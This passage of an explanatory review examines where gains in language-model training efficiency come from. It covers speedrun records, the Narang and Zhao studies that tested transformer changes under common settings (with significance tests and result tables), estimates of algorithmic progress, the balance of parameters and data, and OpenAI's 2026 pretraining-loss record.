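Some records combine different kinds of change. Record 5, for example, also changed the initial values of some matrices, and record 2 combined rotary encoding with a better learning rate. Each speed-up also depends on the changes before it. Record 6 gained 16 per cent by spreading Muon's work across the GPUs, a change that would have been useless before Muon was adopted.

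Most of the gain came from learning more from each token. Over roughly the same period, the number of tokens needed fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 14, while the time fell by a factor of 15. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analysed records up to 2026 and also found that architecture contributed most, and that savings other than fewer FLOPs contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The analysis relied on AI models to classify the records and estimate their FLOPs. The starting code was already well optimised, so systems work had less to improve.

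Few of the ideas were new. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 to inventions, of which Muon was the most influential. Much of the remaining work is search that AI can do. Prime Intellect had AI agents run about 10,000 speedrun experiments and found them very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but poor at coming up with new ideas.

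Some of these gains carry over to larger models, though perhaps not in full. The October 2024 version of the code was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's on the small model. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233 with this code and $576 with Karpathy's, about 2.5 times as much.

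## Do proposed changes to the transformer hold up under a common test?

Papers that propose a change to the transformer usually report an experiment in which the changed model does better. These experiments use different data, code and baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. Two large studies put many changes through a common test. Both measure whether a change makes training more effective, not whether a model needs a part to represent language.

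### More than 40 changes in one codebase

In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google published the first of these studies, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Their baseline had 223 million parameters and learned to fill in missing stretches of text. They reimplemented more than 40 changes in one codebase, kept nearly all the training settings fixed, and usually kept either the number of parameters or the FLOPs close to the baseline's. They then fine-tuned each model on language understanding, summarisation and factual questions, and separately trained it to translate.

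Most of the changes didn't help. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, 13 of them by less than 0.05 nats. Some of the successful variants were small changes, such as gated feed-forward layers and RMSNorm. Others needed more parameters or more time. A mixture-of-experts model had the lowest loss, 1.758 nats compared with the baseline's 1.838, with five times as many parameters and about the same number of FLOPs. Several of the remaining successful variants originated in the codebase the study used.

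Narang and colleagues therefore conjectured that gains depend heavily on implementation details. For example, one variant trained normally with relative positions but didn't reliably converge with learned position vectors. They also asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code for mistakes, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Poor settings could also explain the failures, so the researchers tried 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two outperformed the first attempt. The best reached a loss of 2.265 nats, higher than the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps.

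### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 with the 1.2-billion-parameter model described earlier, comparing 19 changes with a baseline. Every model trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings and used a number of FLOPs within 0.13 per cent of the baseline's. The main measure is the average score on twelve tests, including LAMBADA and multiple-choice questions about science and common sense.

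The new baseline already includes RMSNorm and SwiGLU, two of the small changes that worked in 2021, so there is less left for further changes to improve. GeGLU, for example, was clearly better than the ReLU baseline in 2021 but performed almost the same as SwiGLU in 2026.

To distinguish real gains from chance, the study estimated its noise floor, which is how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. Three baseline runs scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. One of the 19 changes caps attention scores at ±50, a limit they almost never reach in these models, so its run was effectively a fourth baseline. It scored 48.54 per cent, which is consistent with the estimate.

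A difference of two standard deviations normally counts as significant, because chance alone produces one that large only about 5 per cent of the time. But if 19 changes all did nothing, the probability that at least one would pass this test is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, here 19. The new threshold is 0.26 per cent, which requires a difference of about three standard deviations.

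The table shows selected results. Differences are in percentage points, and those at 3 billion parameters are relative to a larger baseline that scored 49.89.

| Change | What it does | Score at 1.2 billion (%) | Difference | Standard deviations | Difference at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | 49.22 | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer | 48.96 | +0.67 | +3.2 | Diverged |
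| Query-key normalisation | Limits the size of attention scores | 48.82 | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Squared ReLU | Replaces SwiGLU | 48.78 | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Query-key normalisation and GeGLU | Combines two changes | 48.63 | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| GeGLU | Replaces SwiGLU | 48.34 | +0.05 | +0.2 | – |
| Baseline | – | 48.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerScale | Multiplies each layer's output by learned numbers that start near zero | 47.38 | −0.91 | −4.4 | – |
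| Hyper-connections, partial version | Adds a second running vector | 46.26 | −2.03 | −9.8 | Diverged |
| Attention residuals | Lets layers choose among earlier outputs | 42.18 | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with text length | 42.08 | −6.21 | −29.9 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Applies a sigmoid to each score instead of a softmax | 32.17 | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

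Before the correction, six changes were significantly better than the baseline, six were significantly worse and seven were not significantly different from it. After the correction, only Softpick and HybridNorm were still significantly better, and five changes were still significantly worse.

Even those two improvements are less certain than they appear in the table, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A t-test, which accounts for this, gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the change did nothing) of about 0.11 for HybridNorm's single run against the three baseline runs, even before the correction. Softpick's three runs are all better than the best baseline run, and comparing the two sets gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 after multiplying by 19. Under this stricter test, none of the improvements is statistically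 significant, but the three largest failures still are.

### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the configurations with 3 billion parameters, again on about 23 billion tokens. HybridNorm diverged with all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its normalisation after the feed-forward layer, which is known to be unstable in deep models. SSMax diverged at step 5,800 and hyper-connections at step 18,300, each in a single run. Of the two changes that passed the correction at 1.2 billion parameters, only Softpick trained without diverging at 3 billion.

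Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters completed training at 3 billion, and all seven scored above it again. Their average lead grew from 0.5 to 1.2 points. However, all seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so an unusually low score in that run would make every change look better than it is.

The seven scores lie within 0.8 points of one another, and the baseline is 0.9 points below the lowest of them. The baseline run would have to be quite unlucky for chance to explain the whole result. If runs vary about as much at 3 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion, at least some of these changes probably help. A second baseline run would be an easy way to check.

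The order of the seven is much less reliable. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, while the combination of query-key normalisation and GeGLU rose from seventh to first. Differences of a few tenths of a point at one size are therefore weak evidence of which change will be best at the next size.

### A small rise in loss and a large drop in scores

Sigmoid attention ended with a loss of 2.547 nats, only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's 2.489, yet its average score fell by 16 points. This is partly because loss is an average over all tokens, while a test can depend on a few difficult ones. Suppose 2 per cent of tokens require finding one particular earlier word, and the model's loss on each of them rises by 2.9 nats. If it predicts everything else as well as before, its average loss rises by only 0.058 nats, the same as the gap in this experiment, but the probability it assigns to the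 right word in those cases falls by a factor of 18.

LAMBADA consists mostly of such cases, and the sigmoid model's accuracy on it fell from 42 per cent to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues explain that without softmax, attention spread too widely to pick out a single token.

The 2.4 per cent figure also understates the gap in loss. The gap is 0.058 nats, whereas query-key normalisation lowered the loss by only 0.012 and training the baseline on different hardware changed it by 0.015. A ranking by loss would therefore also have put sigmoid attention behind the baseline, but the collapse in test scores would have been hard to predict from that ranking.

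Failed lookups can't account for the whole 16-point drop, however. According to Zhao and colleagues, each of the other eleven tests fell by 3 to 8 points, which together with LAMBADA would lower the average by only 6 to 11 points. The model's average of 32 per cent is also close to the roughly 31 per cent that guessing would achieve, which is surprising for a model whose loss is so near the baseline's.

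A mismatch in text length might explain the rest. The version of sigmoid attention in this study divides every weight by the length of the text, *n*. The validation texts had 1,024 tokens, as in training, but most test questions are much shorter. If the program recalculates *n* for each question, the weights in a 50-token question are about 20 times as large as they were in training.

SSMax, whose formula also depends on *n*, shows a similar pattern. Its loss was 0.074 nats higher than the baseline's, and its score was 6.2 points lower. Attention residuals, which don't depend on *n*, had a similar drop in score but a much larger rise in loss, 0.33 nats. Softpick also uses *n*, but only to decide which small weights to drop. Measuring the loss of the sigmoid and SSMax models on short texts would test this explanation.

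The 2021 study had already found that loss is an imperfect guide to test scores. Across its variants, the rank correlation between perplexity and task performance was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for factual questions. One variant, transparent attention, had a loss only 0.036 nats above the baseline's, but it scored 54.3 on language understanding and the baseline scored 71.7. When trained only on translation, it did slightly better than the baseline.

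### Were these the published methods?

Several of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested differ from the designs their inventors proposed. For sigmoid attention, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, recommend computing the weight for a score *s* as

σ(s − ln n)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Zhao and colleagues instead used σ(s + b)/n, where *b* is a learned number that starts at zero. For 1,024 tokens, the two formulas initially give these weights:

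| Score | Recommended formula | Tested formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.00098 |

A token with a score of 10 gets nearly 1,000 times the weight of a token with a score of 0 under the recommended formula, but only twice the weight under the tested one. The model can increase the tested formula's ratio by learning a negative *b*, but no weight can exceed 1/1,024. A head therefore passes on less than a thousandth of even the most relevant token's value vector, unless other matrices grow to compensate.

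Ramapuram and colleagues had already found that dividing by *n* is not enough without a suitable *b* and other adjustments. With their own formula, a model with a billion parameters averaged 49.5 on language tests, against 49.4 for softmax, and one with 7 billion averaged 59.6, against 59.0. The larger model needed an extra normalisation step, which they also added to the softmax model. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) uses the same −ln *n* term so that sigmoid attention can match softmax. The 16-point loss is therefore evidence against one version of sigmoid attention, not against replacing softmax in general.

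The one improvement that passed the correction and trained at both sizes also differs from its published form. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the weights as

max(0, e^(s_i) − 1) / Σ_j |e^(s_j) − 1|

while Zhao and colleagues subtract 1/*n* from each softmax weight and set negative results to zero. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and −1, the published formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20 and 0. The tested one gives 0.37, 0 and 0. Both allow a head to ignore tokens completely, but the published version keeps every token with a positive score, while the tested version keeps only those with more than an equal share of the weight.

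The published version of Softpick fell behind softmax as models grew. Zuhri and colleagues found almost the same training loss for both at 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion Softpick's loss was 0.12 nats higher and its accuracy on language tests was 2.5 to 6 points lower. One possible reason is that 21 per cent of the larger Softpick model's attention heads produced almost no output at the end of training, compared with 9 per cent in the smaller one. The success in Zhao and colleagues' test is therefore better described as a promising result for a new variant than as confirmation of the original.

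A subtler difference may have hurt SSMax's result. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies the scores at each position by a number proportional to ln *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens visible from that position. This factor grows through every training text, so the model learns to handle many values. Zhao and colleagues appear to set *n* to the length of the whole text, which never changed during training. In Nakanishi's own test, SSMax lowered the loss by only about 0.008 nats at 162 million parameters, and the method was mainly meant to help with texts longer than those in training.

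Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an incomplete version of hyper-connections. Their code didn't give the hyper-connections access to a layer's input, so they left out the learned mixing of the running vectors. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had reported that this mixing was important. In a model with a billion parameters, the full method with four vectors lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781 nats, but fixing the mixing weights instead of training them reduced that gain by about 0.02 nats.

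Zhao and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections may help only in much larger models, and they cite positive results from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But Zhu and colleagues reported gains in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the failure. DeepSeek did not add hyper-connections until V4, which uses the constrained form because the ordinary form was often unstable, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The missing parts may therefore not be the only cause of the divergence at 3 billion parameters.

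Some of the study's other claims about which models use which changes are also unreliable. It says that Google's PaLM adopted squared ReLU, but *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of designs, lists SwiGLU. It also says that Llama 3 combines query-key normalisation with GeGLU, but Llama 3 uses SwiGLU. These errors don't affect the measured scores, but they misrepresent which changes large models have adopted.

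### One recipe for every change

Both studies used the same settings for every model. Narang and colleagues argue that a really useful change shouldn't need its own settings, and Zhao and colleagues add that tuning each change separately would bring back the problem of unequal effort. This is the right test for an engineer who wants to add a part to an existing model without retuning it.

The common test is less fair as a test of how good a design can be. Developers chose the usual settings for models much like the baseline, and a learning rate that suits one architecture can hide the merits of another, as the attention-only models showed. These settings probably put LayerScale at a disadvantage. Its multipliers start at 0.0001, so each layer initially contributes almost nothing, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the layers didn't catch up within 23 billion tokens. Earlier work that reported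 gains from LayerScale had tuned other settings to suit that starting value.

The models may also have been too small or their texts too short for some changes to help. Moonshot AI reported gains from attention residuals in a large mixture-of-experts model, while the test used ordinary models with 24 and 28 blocks. Attention residuals failed at this size, so developers of small models shouldn't expect the same gain, but the failure doesn't contradict Moonshot AI's result.

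Query-key normalisation has the best support of the 19 changes. It narrowly misses the corrected threshold, but three runs at 1.2 billion parameters averaged about 0.6 points above the baseline, and the three best models at 3 billion all include it. It also needed no special settings. But the gain is small, and the baseline trained without trouble at both sizes, so query-key normalisation is useful but not essential at this scale.

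## How much of the gain in efficiency came from architecture?

Training a language model to a given quality takes far less computation than it did a decade ago. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how much less from the results of 231 models on three standard collections of text. They fitted all the results with one equation,

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

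where N_eff is the number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and D_eff is the same for the number of training tokens. A newer model therefore counts as bigger than it really is. If both factors double every 16 months, "effective compute", which is proportional to N_eff times D_eff, doubles every 8 months. This is about the rate that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023.

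Gundlach and colleagues quote a total gain of a factor of 22,000, which is what doubling every 8 months gives over 9.6 years. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time is about 5 to 14 months, and over the same period the total would be a factor of 9 million at the lower limit and 300 at the upper. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the estimate may be about ten times too high, because measured efficiency is correlated with the size of the training run.

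An estimate of this kind can't show how much particular inventions contributed, because the equation includes the year but not the inventions. The equation also uses the same yearly gain for small and large models. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the scaling exponents could differ, and these predicted the results nearly as well.

### Adding up the small changes

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the factor of 22,000 by measuring the compute-equivalent gain of one change at a time, in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

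| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding instead of sine and cosine vectors | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, but the measured reduction was 7.9 times. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the four changes made since 2017, which should together have given a factor of 3.55 but gave 1.33. The step from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the predicted total (21.7 / 3.55) and the measured one (7.9 / 1.33).

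That split depends on the method, though. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from fitted power laws. Individual training curves give a total gain of a factor of 5.9, with a factor of 2.7 from the later changes and only 2.2 from the transformer itself.

Other papers give estimates for changes that are hard to test in such small models: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Including them brings the total to 76, which is still about 290 times too small to account for the gain in efficiency.

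### An advantage that grows with scale

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5 nats above the irreducible loss *E*. Gundlach and colleagues propose that the transformer's better scaling exponent explains this growth.

Both figures depend on the fitted curves. The transformer reaches the first loss at about 10^15 FLOPs, but the fits use only data from 10^16 FLOPs upwards. The largest LSTM seems not to have reached the second loss. It had 20.5 million parameters and trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, or about 10^17 FLOPs. At that compute, the fitted LSTM curve is still about 2.9 nats above *E*.

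If the curves are extended to the compute budgets of 2017, the transformer's advantage is about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated about 60-fold, so the two methods roughly agree at that scale.

The changes since 2017 raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat them as a gain that stays constant as compute grows. If the small difference is taken literally, the gain would grow as *C*^0.043 and double over seven orders of magnitude of compute. The gain over the LSTM would grow about 90-fold over the same range.

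### The account for 2023

For a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each step's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

| Step | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
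| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Only the first two steps have gains that depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the logarithm of the total gain. Because these shares are logarithmic, the transformer's 72 per cent is not its share of the FLOPs saved. Without the transformer step, the total gain would have been less than tenfold.

Most of the factor of 2.6 for other changes comes from mixture-of-experts layers, for which Gundlach and colleagues assume a factor of 2. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for activation functions, normalisation, position encodings and learning-rate schedules combined, or less than 4 per cent of the total gain on the logarithmic scale.

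The account explains a 3,360-fold gain, which still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data and tokenisers might explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left both out because the estimates for them were so uncertain.

### Balancing parameters and data

The factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and training data, not from architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

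The gain follows from three formulas. Kaplan's rule is roughly

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

and Hoffmann and colleagues' fit predicts a loss of

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, these give:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

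Under the Chinchilla rule, reaching a loss of 2.22 would take 3.5 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the original budget was 3.7 times as large. Ho and colleagues calculated a similar saving, by a factor of 2 to 4, for the largest models.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this step as correcting a mistake. Later work traced the mistake to Kaplan using small models, leaving out the embedding parameters and giving every run the same warm-up period. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues can't confirm for many models.

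Excluding this step leaves about 84 per cent of the logarithmic total, all of it from architecture except for the tiny effect of the learning-rate schedule. Nearly all of that 84 per cent comes from replacing the LSTM.

### How far to trust the LSTM curve

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The first two factors in the account imply that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs to match an early transformer trained with the 2023 budget and a good balance of data. The LSTM curve therefore has to be extrapolated much further, to more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

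Small errors in the exponent therefore change the total gain greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the losses at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A 25 per cent smaller gap would mean, for example, an LSTM exponent of about 0.0735 instead of 0.067.

The shares vary much less than the total. If the other two factors stay the same, the transformer step accounts for about 63 per cent of the logarithm of the total gain at the low end and 78 per cent at the high end.

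Better tuning could plausibly raise the LSTM's exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might do so. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 recipe. One of these was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats, so the old recipe wasn't always suitable.

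The LSTM was also trained with gradients that flowed back through at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from links across all 128 tokens of a training text. This may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn to keep information beyond that limit. But attention's advantage at long distances is hard to see in texts of only 128 tokens, so longer texts might have widened the gap.

The transformers also got deeper as they got wider, up to 16 blocks, while the LSTMs they were compared with had one layer at every size. In the largest LSTM, token embeddings took up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for processing the text. Gundlach and colleagues also tried LSTMs with two layers, but these were worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

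Replacing an LSTM with a transformer adds skip connections, normalisation, feed-forward layers and the ability to benefit from depth, as well as attention, so the factor of 352 doesn't measure the effect of attention alone. Modern recurrent layers inside transformer-style blocks do far better than LSTMs, and Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in scaling exponents between hybrids and transformers. The LSTM's poor exponent is therefore probably due in part to the rest of its design, and not only to its lack of attention.

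### The gain depends on the baseline

When a gain grows with compute, its size depends on what the new method is compared with. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at this rate but whose design stays the same. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

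Developers with small budgets have also gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from algorithms at 10^16 FLOPs is perhaps 20-fold. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware performance every two years, would give a 32-fold gain over ten years.

The same dependence on scale makes good ideas hard to recognise early. In a small test, an architecture with a better exponent might look only slightly better than the old one, or even worse.

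### Model changes against better data

Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment from September 2026 that measured the effects of model design and data separately. The experimenters took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Each recipe included the architecture, optimiser, starting values and learning-rate schedule. All models used the same tokeniser and a context of 2,048 tokens, and were trained with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs.

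Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the experimenters used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. These are the gains at 10^19 FLOPs:

| What changed | From (2019) | To (2025) | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | – | – | about 15× | 1.57× |

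Changes to the data multiplied efficiency by a factor 3.2 times as large as changes to the model recipe did. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for two-thirds of the combined gain and the recipe for one-third.

As with the ablations, multiplying the separate gains is misleading, since it gives a 44-fold combined gain while the measured yearly rate implies only about 15-fold. The experimenters nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. That analysis used a budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs and only one run for each combination.

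The factor of 3.7 fits the account by Gundlach and colleagues reasonably well. They attribute most of the progress to the move to transformers, which the experiment leaves out because GPT-2 was already one. The changes since 2017 that they considered gave a factor of 1.33 or 2.7, depending on the method, and OLMo-2 adds others, such as query-key normalisation and better starting values. Both results suggest that refinements to the transformer have saved a modest amount of computation in small models.

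The two accounts differ much more on data, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute at most a threefold gain. They base this limit on a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. The same comparison reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. UltraFineWeb dates from 2025, after the period that Gundlach and colleagues cover, so the disagreement comes partly from comparing different years.

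Part of the gain may also come from the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a large dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse in the experiment than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suspect that such text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. UltraFineWeb, by contrast, was filtered using a classifier trained to predict which data will improve a model's performance. Tests of coding or medical knowledge might have ranked the datasets differently.

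The gain from data may also be smaller in large models. The experimenters point out that a small model has less capacity to spare for poor text than a large one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on it many times works less well than training on a larger, slightly worse collection.

Multiplying the 3,360-fold gain by a further factor of 12 for data would reduce the transformer's share of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 72 to 55 per cent. This is only a rough guide to how much the share depends on data, because the two figures cover different periods.

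### Changes that make large runs possible

The experimenters warn against concluding that model design mattered little after 2019. They think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become too slow. Better placement of normalisation, better starting values, mixture-of-experts layers and FlashAttention all address these problems, few of which arise in a run of 10^19 FLOPs.

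Small experiments can miss the benefit of changes that make large training runs more stable. Suppose an old recipe trains a small model as well as a new one does, but diverges in every run above 10^23 FLOPs. A small experiment would measure an efficiency gain of 1, meaning no improvement, even though no amount of compute would let the old recipe match the new one's results at 10^24 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which save few FLOPs but make training more reliable.

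Savings in memory and running time, such as those from sharing keys and values between query heads, are missing from these accounts too.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which provides evidence from much larger models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. An unreleased model left out of the fit has reached a loss of 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

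Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and that loss began to fall rapidly with GPT-5.3. Pretraining methods may still have improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because a large gain in efficiency, such as reaching the same loss with a tenth of the compute, wouldn't appear on a graph of loss against time.

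The sudden fall doesn't have to come from one new architecture either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then trained several larger models. If so, the graph shows the combined effect of more compute and many changes to the method. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement, since the test set is small and the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser.

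Translating these losses into compute is difficult because nobody knows the irreducible loss for this text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list an unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose the floor is 0.5 nats and the scaling exponent is 0.093, as in the small transformers. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged method would then take

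(0.41 / 0.26)^(1/0.093) ≈ 130

times as much compute. With a floor of 0.6, it would take about 1,200 times as much. Even if the floor were known, one would still have to subtract the growth in actual compute and then separate architecture from data and optimisers.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said better algorithms had let models improve with the same compute or less.

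These statements are strong evidence that compute alone doesn't explain recent progress, but "algorithms" covers much more than architecture. Reinforcement learning is one large part. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute.

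Models may also differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is a reason why OpenAI's pretraining loss broke its earlier trend while broader measures of capability did not.

Estimates of efficiency gains based on test scores can't isolate the effect of architecture, because they can also include improvements made after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their benchmark results, puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues.

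Developers could measure the gain from their own pretraining methods more directly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how they probably do it. In its example, with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company calculates from the 2025 scaling curve that the old method would need 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold.

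Some of this gain may depend on the larger budget. To check, the company could train the 2026 method with the 2025 budget. If the old method would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. Davidson expects the difference between the two gains to be small for methods one year apart. It is much larger between LSTMs and the models of 2023.

Even this calculation measures the gain from the whole training method. To isolate the gain from architecture, a company would have to train and retune its old architecture at the new scale, with the new data and optimiser.
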